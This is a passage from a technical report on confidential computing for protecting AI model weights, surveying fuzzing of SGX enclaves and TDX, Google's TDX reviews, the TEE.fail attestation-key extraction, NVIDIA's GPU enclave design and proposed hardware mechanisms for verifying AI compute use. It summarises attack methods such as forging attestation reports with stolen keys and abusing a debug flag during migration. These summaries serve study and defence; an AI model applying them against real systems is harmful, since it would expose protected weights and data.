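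Putting an operating system inside the enclave adds a lot of code that wasn't written to run there. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers have traditionally defended the kernel against malicious programs running on top of it and against a few outside connections, such as networks and USB ports. In a CVM, the attacker may be the hypervisor underneath. The kernel still has to rely on the hypervisor for things like network data, and anything the hypervisor returns may be malicious.

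### Fuzzing SGX enclaves outside SGX

SGX programs are prone to the same input-checking flaws as TAs. *TeeRex* (2020) applied symbolic execution to publicly available enclaves and found vulnerabilities in two fingerprint drivers, three libraries for encrypted network connections, and a project published by Intel.

*SGXFuzz* (Cloosters, Willbold and colleagues, 2022) instead used coverage-guided fuzzing to test 30 open- and closed-source enclaves. It found 79 new bugs, some of which earned bounties totalling $13,000.

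The researchers ran the enclaves outside SGX. A fuzzer needs to return its target to a clean state after each test, but software cannot simply copy a running SGX enclave, so the tester has to build a new one and measure its contents each time. On common processors at the time, all the enclaves on a machine had to share less than 128 megabytes of protected memory, which limited how many tests could run in parallel.

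SGXFuzz extracts the enclave's code and runs it as an ordinary program. When the code reaches an SGX-only instruction, the processor raises an error and SGXFuzz emulates the instruction, for example by supplying a made-up key. All other instructions run directly on the processor at full speed. Intel Processor Trace, Intel's counterpart to Arm's trace unit, records the branches.

A request to an SGX enclave often consists of several buffers that point to one another, and a tester without the source code doesn't know the layout. SGXFuzz works it out from memory errors by placing a forbidden zone directly after each buffer. Suppose an enclave expects its input to be an eight-byte address that leads to a 16-byte message:

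1. SGXFuzz starts with an empty buffer, so the enclave's first read lands in the forbidden zone.
2. SGXFuzz enlarges the buffer until it holds eight random bytes.
3. The enclave treats those bytes as an address, which causes an error at that address.
4. Because the address matches the bytes in the buffer, SGXFuzz replaces them with the address of a second buffer.
5. It enlarges the second buffer until the errors stop, at 16 bytes.

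Some bugs matter more in SGX than elsewhere. In an ordinary program, using a null pointer (one that points to address zero) usually just crashes the program. SGX is designed for the case where the attacker controls the operating system. Such an attacker can choose what data the enclave reads at address zero, so the same mistake can become a security flaw.

*EnclaveFuzz* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 open-source enclaves and found 162 bugs in 14 of them. The fuzzer needs the source code, from which it extracts the format of requests. It also adds checks for memory errors and SGX-specific mistakes, whereas SGXFuzz mostly relies on crashes to detect bugs.

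Besides requests, EnclaveFuzz mutates the values that host functions return to the enclave and the host memory that the enclave reads directly. A malicious host can return any value and can change that memory at any time. For example, an enclave might check that a length in host memory is at most 100, then read the length again before copying the data. The host could change the length to 10,000 between the two reads. A fuzzer that fixes the whole input before each test would miss this kind of bug.

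On average, EnclaveFuzz got past the automatic input checks and reached the developers' own code nearly 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues put this at 2.94 times SGXFuzz's rate. EnclaveFuzz also covered about 3.6 times as much code as SGXFuzz. The bug totals are harder to compare because the two papers tested different sets of programs.

EnclaveFuzz replaces Intel's support library with a faster one of its own, so the program it tests differs from the one a customer runs and has a different hash. Its findings concern the developer's source code, and it would miss a flaw in the part of Intel's library that it replaces. SGXFuzz avoids this problem because it runs the code that SGX would load.

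### Trace in debug and production enclaves

According to Intel's processor manual, Intel Processor Trace works normally in SGX debug enclaves, which are used for development, but does not record branches in production enclaves, which customers rely on. An attribute bit in each enclave determines which type it is. In a production enclave, the trace unit can still produce timing packets, but these don't reveal which code is running. Cloosters and colleagues write that Processor Trace cannot record genuine enclaves, which is true only of production enclaves.

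But software outside a debug enclave can read and write its memory, according to Intel's *Enclave Code Debug and Profiling*, a chapter of the same manual. The owner of model weights should therefore never send a decryption key to one. An SGX attestation report includes the debug bit, so a verifier can reject debug enclaves if it checks that bit as well as the hash of the code.

This arrangement suits testers better than the one on phones, where the manufacturer usually disables secure-world trace for the whole device. A developer with an SGX machine can trace a debug version of an enclave without needing a prototype or weakening the production enclaves on the same machine. However, trace is available only for debug enclaves, which do not hold real secrets.

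Debug and production enclaves share most software flaws, because both can run the same instructions. A request that makes a debug enclave write past the end of a buffer will probably do the same in production. But a test in debug mode cannot show whether production mode keeps outside software out of the enclave's memory, because debug mode deliberately lets it in.

Neither SGXFuzz nor EnclaveFuzz used debug mode for fuzzing. Debug mode would have made processor trace available, but resets would still have been slow and protected memory would still have been limited.

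TDX has a similar flag for CVMs. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that setting this flag gives the hypervisor access to the CVM's private memory and processor state. The attestation report includes the flag, and a verifier should treat any CVM that has it set as untrusted.

The TDX module also has a debug version, but it runs only on Intel's development systems, so outside testers face much the same problem as phone testers without a prototype. However, Intel publishes the module's source code, which phone manufacturers rarely do for their TEEs.

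### The operating system inside the virtual machine

In *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy*, Reshetova, Lengyel and other Intel engineers describe how they tried to prepare Linux for a malicious hypervisor. They began by disabling everything that a CVM could do without. By default, their kernel accepts only four drivers for devices on the main hardware bus, which provide networking, storage, a console and file sharing. A CVM that runs an AI model on a GPU would need another driver, which someone would have to examine separately.

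Even after these cuts, well over 1,500 places in the kernel could take input from the host. The engineers found them with a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. People then checked each place and marked it as safe or as a concern.

Fuzzing was used to check this audit. It tested the places on the list, looked for others that the analyser had missed, and verified that the supposedly disabled code did not run. The project's tools compare the fuzzer's coverage with the audit list, so a reviewer can see whether the untested code handles data from the host, which a coverage percentage alone would not show.

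The fuzzer, kAFL, uses hardware trace and requires a processor with Intel Processor Trace, according to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms. But the engineers ran it in an emulation of TDX, which they built to test the software before the hardware was available. As in SGXFuzz, they traced code meant for an enclave while it ran outside one. *TDVFuzz* uses the same tools on the virtual firmware that starts a TDX machine.

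*Trust Domain Extensions Guest Fuzzing Framework for Security Vulnerability Detection* also reports fuzzing a Linux kernel in an emulated TDX environment. The fuzzing found flaws in how the kernel sets up devices, handles errors in calls to the hypervisor, and seeds its random number generator. Many arose because developers relied on values from the hypervisor without checking them properly.

Reshetova and colleagues say their approach does not guarantee complete security. They also point out that the number of problems found does not show whether the kernel is secure, and they consider a record of trouble-free use stronger evidence. Such a record can only come after people have entrusted their data to the system.

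In *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, Kleen and Reshetova expect many aspects of their TDX security design to apply to AMD's confidential VMs, because those also aim to remove the need to trust the host.

### The reviews of TDX

A flaw in the TDX module may be worse than one in a customer's kernel, because the module separates every CVM on the machine from the host. Google has reviewed the module twice with Intel's help, relying mainly on source code.

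*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) examined version 1.0 of TDX and the software that loads it. Google Project Zero (2023), Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, took part and describes the source code as pre-release. According to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*, the nine-month review identified 81 potential attack vectors and ten confirmed vulnerabilities. Intel fixed nine in the code and changed its written guidance to address the tenth. The reviewers had no machine that could run TDX.

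Version 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running CVM to another server, and the ability to run virtual machines inside a CVM. These features added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed this version and found at least six vulnerabilities.

Google's second review also covered version 1.5. Swidowski and colleagues spent five months on it in 2025, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's account of the project (Valamehr, 2026). This time they had a TDX server and wrote a toolkit for sending requests to the production version of the module. They also read the code by hand, ran static analysis tools, and used Google's Gemini models to look for flaws. They do not list fuzzing or processor trace among their methods.

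They found five vulnerabilities, and Valamehr counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. The most serious vulnerability affected CVMs whose settings allow migration. After the owner had attested such a CVM with the debug flag off and sent it confidential data, a malicious hypervisor could turn the flag on during a migration and read the CVM's memory.

The flaw depended on the order of the hypervisor's requests and could be exploited without a crash, so a fuzzer would have needed a rule such as "migration never turns on the debug flag" to detect it. The flaw also shows why one attestation report may not be enough. The report was correct when the owner received it, but Swidowski and colleagues note that nothing alerts a CVM when the trusted software underneath it changes after a migration.

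Three of the other vulnerabilities involved speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early based on a prediction and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache that reveal secrets, without causing a crash.

Gemini was particularly useful for finding these. It examined 97 of the module's functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports, which the researchers spent three days reducing to 16 distinct patterns. Intel had already fixed nine, five were new, and two would be exploitable only on different hardware. For memory errors and logic bugs, checking the reports was the main bottleneck. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models have since been released.

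Intel did not give the reviewers the source code for MCHECK, an undocumented component that checks that the server's configuration is suitable for TDX. The review excluded side-channel attacks that leak a CVM's pattern of memory accesses.

Intel released fixes for the five vulnerabilities between September and December 2025. It planned to wait until it had published the details in February 2026 before starting the process that lets attestation distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. So for some months, an unpatched machine could presumably still attest as up to date. Google says it had never enabled live migration for its customers' CVMs, so the most serious flaw did not expose them.

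In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) reported several further vulnerabilities in TDX firmware that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers.

The table summarises how researchers have tested SGX and TDX.

| Work | Target | Access | Where the code ran | Hardware trace | Flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
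| *TeeRex* | Public SGX enclaves | Binary | Symbolic execution | No | Flaws in six projects |
| Cloosters and colleagues | 30 SGX enclaves | Binary | Outside SGX | Yes | 79 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 SGX enclaves | Source code, with instrumentation | Outside SGX | No | 162 |
| Reshetova and colleagues | Linux kernel for TDX | Source code | Emulated TDX | Yes | No total given |
| Aktas and colleagues | TDX 1.0 | Source code | No TDX machine available | Not on TDX hardware | 10 |
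| Swidowski and colleagues | TDX 1.5 | Source code | Production module on a TDX server | None listed | 5, plus 35 lesser findings |

Hardware trace worked in these tests because the code ran outside a production enclave. The one project that tested a production enclave system on real hardware did not use hardware trace.

### Leaks that need no faulty request

Some attacks exploit what the hardware reveals while correct software is running. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA, and Google showed that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a CVM by observing shared parts of the processor, such as its caches. The attack works on programs whose memory accesses depend on secret data. In April 2026, Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can avoid this by following its programming guidelines.

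Differential testing could help find such leaks, but Intel's response leaves that work to whoever writes the software inside the CVM. That software might include an entire AI serving system.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed a more fundamental problem in *TEE.fail*. With physical access and under $1,000 of equipment, they obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. Earlier research had put the equipment cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. The team also extracted signing keys from a CVM on AMD's latest server processors, despite a new AMD feature meant to prevent similar attacks by software.

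Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report about any software, whether or not it is running in an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, notes that the researchers' forged TDX report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* adds that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CVM.

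The consequences go beyond the machine under attack. Suppose a program for serving an AI model has passed years of fuzzing and has a formal proof of correctness, and the weights' owner sends the decryption key only to machines that report the program's hash. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could report the same hash from an unprotected machine and receive the decryption key. The tests would still be valid, but they wouldn't protect the weights, because the attacker's machine wouldn't be running the tested program.

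Fuzzing could not have found TEE.fail, even with complete coverage and a perfect oracle, because no software input causes the flaw. Chuang and colleagues blame the way current server processors encrypt memory. SGX on PCs had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up some of the earlier safeguards to raise the limit to one terabyte. Large AI models need the extra space, so returning to the old design would not help their owners much.

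### Physical access and the vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models. SecurityWeek notes that they had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, two related attacks on servers with an older type of memory. According to the Ritual developer, Intel assigned no CVE number to TEE.fail and AMD plans no firmware update. Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips with a microcode update, so those chips will remain vulnerable.

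The Linux kernel documentation says that TDX protects CVMs from the host and from "physical attacks", and a customer who took this literally would expect more than Intel promises. According to Chuang and colleagues, the vendors assume that the data centre operator keeps the machines physically secure, while many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator.

The attack is still hard to carry out in a well-run data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and argues that tampering with a live server there would be hard to hide. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks it is a mistake to expect confidential computing to remove the need to trust the host. In her view, its purpose is to make it too expensive to force a cloud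 company to hand over customers' data.

That argument works for an AI company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest employee. It is weaker for a company that has to put its weights in a data centre whose owner it doesn't trust. Standard attestation can't distinguish the two situations. The Ritual developer points out that a TDX report from Google's cloud contains no signature tying the machine to Google's buildings, so the same firmware on a TDX server in a basement would produce a report that looks the same.

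Most of the later responses try to fill this gap by establishing where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some projects have begun to verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only chips whose locations they know. Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a particular chip identifier. Resetting the chip's SGX keys changes the identifier and invalidates earlier endorsements, which helps after a suspected theft. When the Ritual developer wrote about the scheme, it was optional and Intel had not yet released the tools.

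This endorsement identifies the operator, which helps if the weights' owner trusts that company to guard its machines, but it cannot protect the weights from the operator. The same problem arises if a government wants an enclave to certify how a foreign data centre uses its chips, because the party under inspection would be vouching for the machine's physical security.

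## NVIDIA confidential computing: protecting model weights on the GPU

Most of a large AI model's computation runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. A CVM on the server's main processor can protect the weights only until they move to the GPU. NVIDIA therefore added an enclave to its data-centre GPUs, beginning with the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. The GPU's enclave works only together with an Intel or AMD CVM.

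### What the enclave has to do

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for running a model on a machine that the model's owner doesn't control. The chip needs readable weights. In theory, homomorphic encryption could avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and that should be only inside the enclave.

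Everywhere else, the weights stay encrypted. A key management system, which releases keys under set rules, holds the key that decrypts them. The release has four steps:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed attestation report.
2. The key management system checks the report's signature and measurements.
3. If they are acceptable, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends the result back.
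4. The enclave recovers the weights' key with its private key, which nobody else has.

The operator relays these messages but cannot read the key inside them. The owner has to choose where the key management system runs. The cloud provider's service is convenient, but anyone who can edit its access rules can obtain the weights. Using the owner's server avoids this, but that server then has to verify attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. The owner also has to revoke approval for old enclave versions, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw and receive the key.

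For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to the two highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. These levels require that the enclave itself generates and stores the encryption key, that the code is audited beforehand, and that the hardware resists physical attacks. TEE.fail showed that current Intel and AMD servers do not meet the last requirement.

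Some companies are trying to standardise the release rules. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such attempt, by OPAQUE. The company's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

NVIDIA's GPUs have native support for joining an enclave, which means they have their own isolation, encryption and attestation. A GPU or other accelerator without these features can serve as an extension of the CPU enclave, with hardware rules that stop other software from reaching the accelerator. Data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

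### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025) reconstructs how the H100 protects data. The host copies the encrypted weights into the CVM. Once the CVM has the key, it decrypts them in its private memory, which the processor encrypts so the host can't read them.

The weights must next cross PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's threat model assumes that the operator can record or change anything that crosses it. The GPU also has no direct access to the CVM's private memory. Software in the CVM therefore re-encrypts the weights with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The host can read this buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

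The GPU's copy engine fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues inferred part of this stage because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on its GPUs.

The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in a protected region of its memory, which a firewall in the chip blocks the host from reading. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections inside, because NVIDIA considers this impractical.

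### The GPU's security processors

Three small processors on the GPU manage this protection. All three use RISC-V, an open instruction set unrelated to Arm's.

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP) before launching it. The GSP manages the GPU and takes commands from NVIDIA's driver in the CVM. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the GSP and the driver agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six protect communication with the GSP, and six protect data and commands sent to the third processor, SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines. Each engine uses two keys for the operating system and two for ordinary programs, one for each direction of transfer.

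SEC2 exists specifically for confidential computing. It checks signed commands and wipes the GPU's memory so that the next customer cannot read the previous customer's data. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also sets up the protected region and produces the attestation report, but according to an NVIDIA presentation, the FSP produces the report. Gu and colleagues could not determine which account is right. Users have to trust both processors either way, but a tester would want to know which one produces the report, because a flaw in its firmware could make the report false.

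### The GPU's attestation chain

Secure boot checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The operator can also change the GPU's security settings. A verifier therefore needs a report of the firmware version and the current settings.

The GPU derives its attestation key at startup from measurements of its firmware and hardware fuses. A chain of five certificates, including NVIDIA's root certificate, authenticates the key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the other certificates have been revoked.

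The verifier then requests the report, which contains 64 measurements, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. If all the measurements match, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

In the setup Gu and colleagues describe, this verifier runs inside the CVM, so a remote owner must first establish that the CVM is genuine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a CVM that sends evidence about the CPU and GPU to an external service, which releases the key to the weights only if both pass verification. That service can delegate the GPU check to NVIDIA. The owner then relies on NVIDIA for the chip, its firmware, the reference values and the verification result. The combined result also depends on the CPU's report, so TEE.fail undermines it too.

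### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so several GPUs share the work and exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Early software for Hopper let a CVM use only one confidential GPU. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list a Protected PCIe mode for eight Hopper GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons, so someone who could tap those connections might read or change the data.

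Blackwell, the second generation, can encrypt NVLink. The third, Rubin, extends the enclave to a whole rack of servers.

| Generation | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Not encrypted in Protected PCIe mode |
| Blackwell | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted |
| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | Encrypted | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |

VentureBeat describes the Rubin rack as the first to protect processors, GPUs and the connections between them as one system. The rack contains 36 of NVIDIA's own CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported in January 2026 that partners would begin offering the rack in the second half of the year.

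A set of standards called Trusted I/O may eventually eliminate the staging buffer by letting an attested GPU read the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted link. This would remove a step in which software might leave data unencrypted by mistake. Linux gained initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell at about that time.

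NVIDIA has also begun to offer confidential computing without virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal in October, for developers of frontier models who rent whole servers from other companies. According to NVIDIA, the AI company operates and verifies the environment itself and does not have to trust the infrastructure provider. The provider still has physical possession of the servers.

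### The cost of the encryption

Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential mode on an H100 reduced a language model's throughput by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential hosting, but they also report losses of 30% to 40% with serving software in its standard form and 10% to 13% when training on eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, which matches only the well-configured case.

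Most of the avoidable loss comes from sending the GPU many small commands. Each command passes through an encrypted channel to the GSP, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, Asad and Grunseid ran a small language model that sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The predicted delay is:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step took about 4.5 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.8 in confidential mode, a measured delay of 2.3 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode more than doubled the time when the program sent them separately, but added only 4% when the program bundled them.

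Encryption reduces NVLink bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18%, and bundling does not help. Training slows down more than serving because GPUs exchange more data during training.

The weights cross PCIe only when the model loads, and then stay in GPU memory. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, loading it would take about 40 seconds in confidential mode and 3 seconds without it.

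With slowdowns this small, speed is no longer a strong reason for an AI company to leave its weights unprotected. But Asad and Grunseid tested only performance. They took the security properties as given, including their claim that the B200 keeps weights encrypted in its memory.

### What outsiders could examine on the H100

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, looked for weaknesses in the protection itself. They used H100 GPUs with CVMs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's kernel driver was the only open-source part of the system, so they instrumented it to record its exchanges with the GPU. They also replaced the encryption library that CUDA uses with a version that logged each call, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and presentations.

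One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the addresses through which software configures the chip. The researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the relevant address range on two H100s. About 330,000 returned a value other than zero or an error in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 do, and the researchers ask it to explain why they need to be visible.

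They then examined six routes by which data or commands cross PCIe.

| Kind of finding | What the host can observe or change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted message headers | Sizes and positions of messages between the driver and the GSP | Reveals the type of some commands; may let the host disturb their order |
| Timing | Large transfers take longer than small ones | May reveal something about the work in progress |
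| Unprotected queue data | Pointers to the commands waiting for SEC2 | Exposes activity; may disturb execution |
| Unprotected completion signals | Notices from SEC2 that a task is done | May mislead the driver |

None of these findings gives the operator the weights. The messages' contents stay encrypted, and SEC2 rejects altered commands. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) conclude in their conference slides, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, that the system protects bulk data "but not always the context around it". They recommend encrypting the headers and queue data as well, and making transfer times less revealing.

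The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but the paper does not describe a reply. It mentions that newer driver versions use separate keys for wiping memory where older versions reused one, but does not explain why NVIDIA made the change.

Gu and colleagues did not examine most of the GPU's own code. They could observe the inputs and outputs of the three security processors, but not what the firmware did in between. They label several conclusions as speculation, including the one about how CUDA protects the commands that start a calculation.

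### Trace and the GPU's firmware

Testing this firmware is much the same as testing a TA on a retail phone. The firmware is closed and signed, and the tester sees only the replies. On phones, CROWBAR solved the problem with Arm's trace unit, but the GPU's security processors are RISC-V designs and don't contain one. Gu and colleagues describe no equivalent trace facility and report no trace-based test, and NVIDIA's public descriptions of confidential computing mention neither. The phone results therefore don't indicate how well trace-guided fuzzing would work on this firmware.

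NVIDIA provides tracing for programs that run on the GPU's main computing units, but Asad and Grunseid found that it turns off in confidential mode. NVIDIA designed it this way so that the tools cannot leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to enable the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands. As with SGX, testers can observe more only in a mode that customers should not use for real secrets.

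Trace also would not help the host get altered commands past the GSP's checks. A TA has to interpret any request that Android's kernel sends it. NVIDIA's development kit lists 1,588 commands for the GSP, but in confidential mode the GSP checks each command it receives with a key that only the CVM and the GPU have. If the host changes a command at random, the check fails before the GSP acts on the contents, and coverage guidance does not help with checks of this kind.

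A tester inside the CVM has the key and can send valid commands. A customer, or somebody who had taken over the customer's CVM, could use a flaw found from there against the GPU, but the operator might not be able to.

Intel's trace-guided fuzzing of the Linux kernel for TDX did not cover the code that passes the weights to the GPU, because Intel's default configuration did not allow a GPU driver.

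### When a crash does not matter

The operator of a rented GPU would gain very little by crashing its firmware, since they can already switch the machine off. Gu and colleagues therefore leave attacks on availability out of their account of the threat model, and NVIDIA states that an operator can refuse to start a customer's work or stop it at any time. The enclave is meant to prevent the operator from reading or secretly changing the work, but it does not guarantee that the work will finish.

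Flaws that only stop the GPU would fall outside the threat model, however many there were. If fuzzing GPU firmware produced a list of crashes like SyzTrust's, which consisted mostly of pointer errors, a tester would therefore have to work out which flaws could also expose or alter data. A write past the end of a buffer might, so the tester could not ignore crashes.

The distinction between denial of service and a breach of confidentiality or integrity is not always obvious. In the first version of their paper, Gu and colleagues classified host interference with SEC2's command queue as denial of service, and therefore out of scope, because SEC2 would reject any altered command. In a later version, they concluded from the same observations that the weakness exposes information and partly undermines the integrity of execution.

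Leaks, however, matter a great deal here. Gu and colleagues found that unencrypted headers and transfer times revealed information during the system's normal operation, so a fuzzer that detects only faults would have missed both.

### The software that handles the weights

An enclave for a language model contains far more software than a TA, or even the 448-kilobyte TEE in SyzTrust's example. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel, the container software Docker, and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch among the components whose flaws could endanger the enclave. The enclave also needs NVIDIA's drivers and an inference server, the program that accepts users' requests and runs the model on them.

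The trusted code is this large partly because TDX protects a whole virtual machine. An SGX enclave can instead run on a small library that provides only the operating-system functions a program needs, as Chrapek and colleagues note. But they found TDX much easier to work with, especially for complex programs, which helps explain why people accept the extra trusted code.

Attestation can confirm which version of all this software is running, but NVIDIA says its design "doesn't prevent vulnerabilities within the application". A flaw in the inference server could be worse than one in a TA because the server may accept requests from anyone on the internet, so an attacker would not need access to the data centre or the host. An attacker who took over the server through a malformed request could read the weights from inside the enclave and might be able to send them out with the model's answers.

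The most direct remedy is to include less software. NVIDIA's reference design uses a stripped-down operating system inside the CVM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the model needs. They also want everyone involved to be able to audit the source code and build the program independently. If the builds are identical, the owner knows that the program whose hash appears in the attestation report was built from the audited code.

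*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the AI company Cohere intends to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak customers' data.

But an audit or a fuzzing campaign covers one version, and this software changes quickly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic hope that a well-designed enclave program could serve many models with few updates, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest this may be difficult. The two researchers used two versions of the inference server vLLM within several weeks, and some of their best results required a patched version of another server, SGLang. Each change gives the program a new hash. The owner of the weights then has to decide whether the earlier tests still apply, approve the new version, and eventually withdraw the old one.

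Hardware trace would add little to the testing of this software. vLLM, SGLang, PyTorch and Linux are open source, so testers can instrument them and run them on ordinary computers. The closed parts are harder to test, particularly the firmware of the three security processors. For the highest security level, RAND recommends that the owner of a model employ experts to search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. Those experts would probably need NVIDIA's cooperation to examine the firmware as thoroughly as the open-source software.

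## Hardware proposed for certifying AI compute

NVIDIA designed its enclave to protect a model from the company that runs the machine. Some AI governance proposals would use similar hardware to let a regulator or another country check what that company has done with its chips. Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are functions built into AI chips or their firmware to report on or limit how the chips are used.

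*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideas and open questions from an August 2024 workshop. It focuses on chips because they are physical objects from a handful of companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would barely affect other electronics.

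The proposals vary in how much new hardware they need. One would seal a second processor in with every AI chip, another would use the enclaves that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already sell, and a third would only check a chip's location.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to the data and instructions passing in either direction. Its design and code would be public so that rival countries could inspect them.

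Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each guarantee processor would count the operations its own chip contributes to a training run. The processors would then add up their counts over authenticated connections and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The other country would not learn the exact total or how the model works.

The guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by stopping the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless it installs an update regularly, such as every three months. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together could set the rules, and they leave that choice open.

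The signed statement is true only if the guarantee processor receives accurate information about the chip's work, counts correctly, keeps its signing key secret and rejects unauthorised updates. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare sources of information about the chip's work, including its memory, network traffic and power use. A prototype already measures power use, which is hard to falsify without physical changes but mostly helps to identify the type of work.

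For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", in which everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also recheck some of the chip's calculations. An NVIDIA Blackwell chip has 192 computing units, so rechecking one unit's work would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

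The enclosure has a separate job, which depends on what the owner has promised. If other parties only want to check past use, tampering just has to leave signs that an inspector can see. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break in and keep using the chip. The enclosure would then have to detect the attempt, erase the keys and permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

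*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and Aarne wanted a design ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that adding the hardware to all leading AI chips could take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, bringing the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be faster, but an owner might find it easier to disconnect.

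### Signed records from existing enclaves

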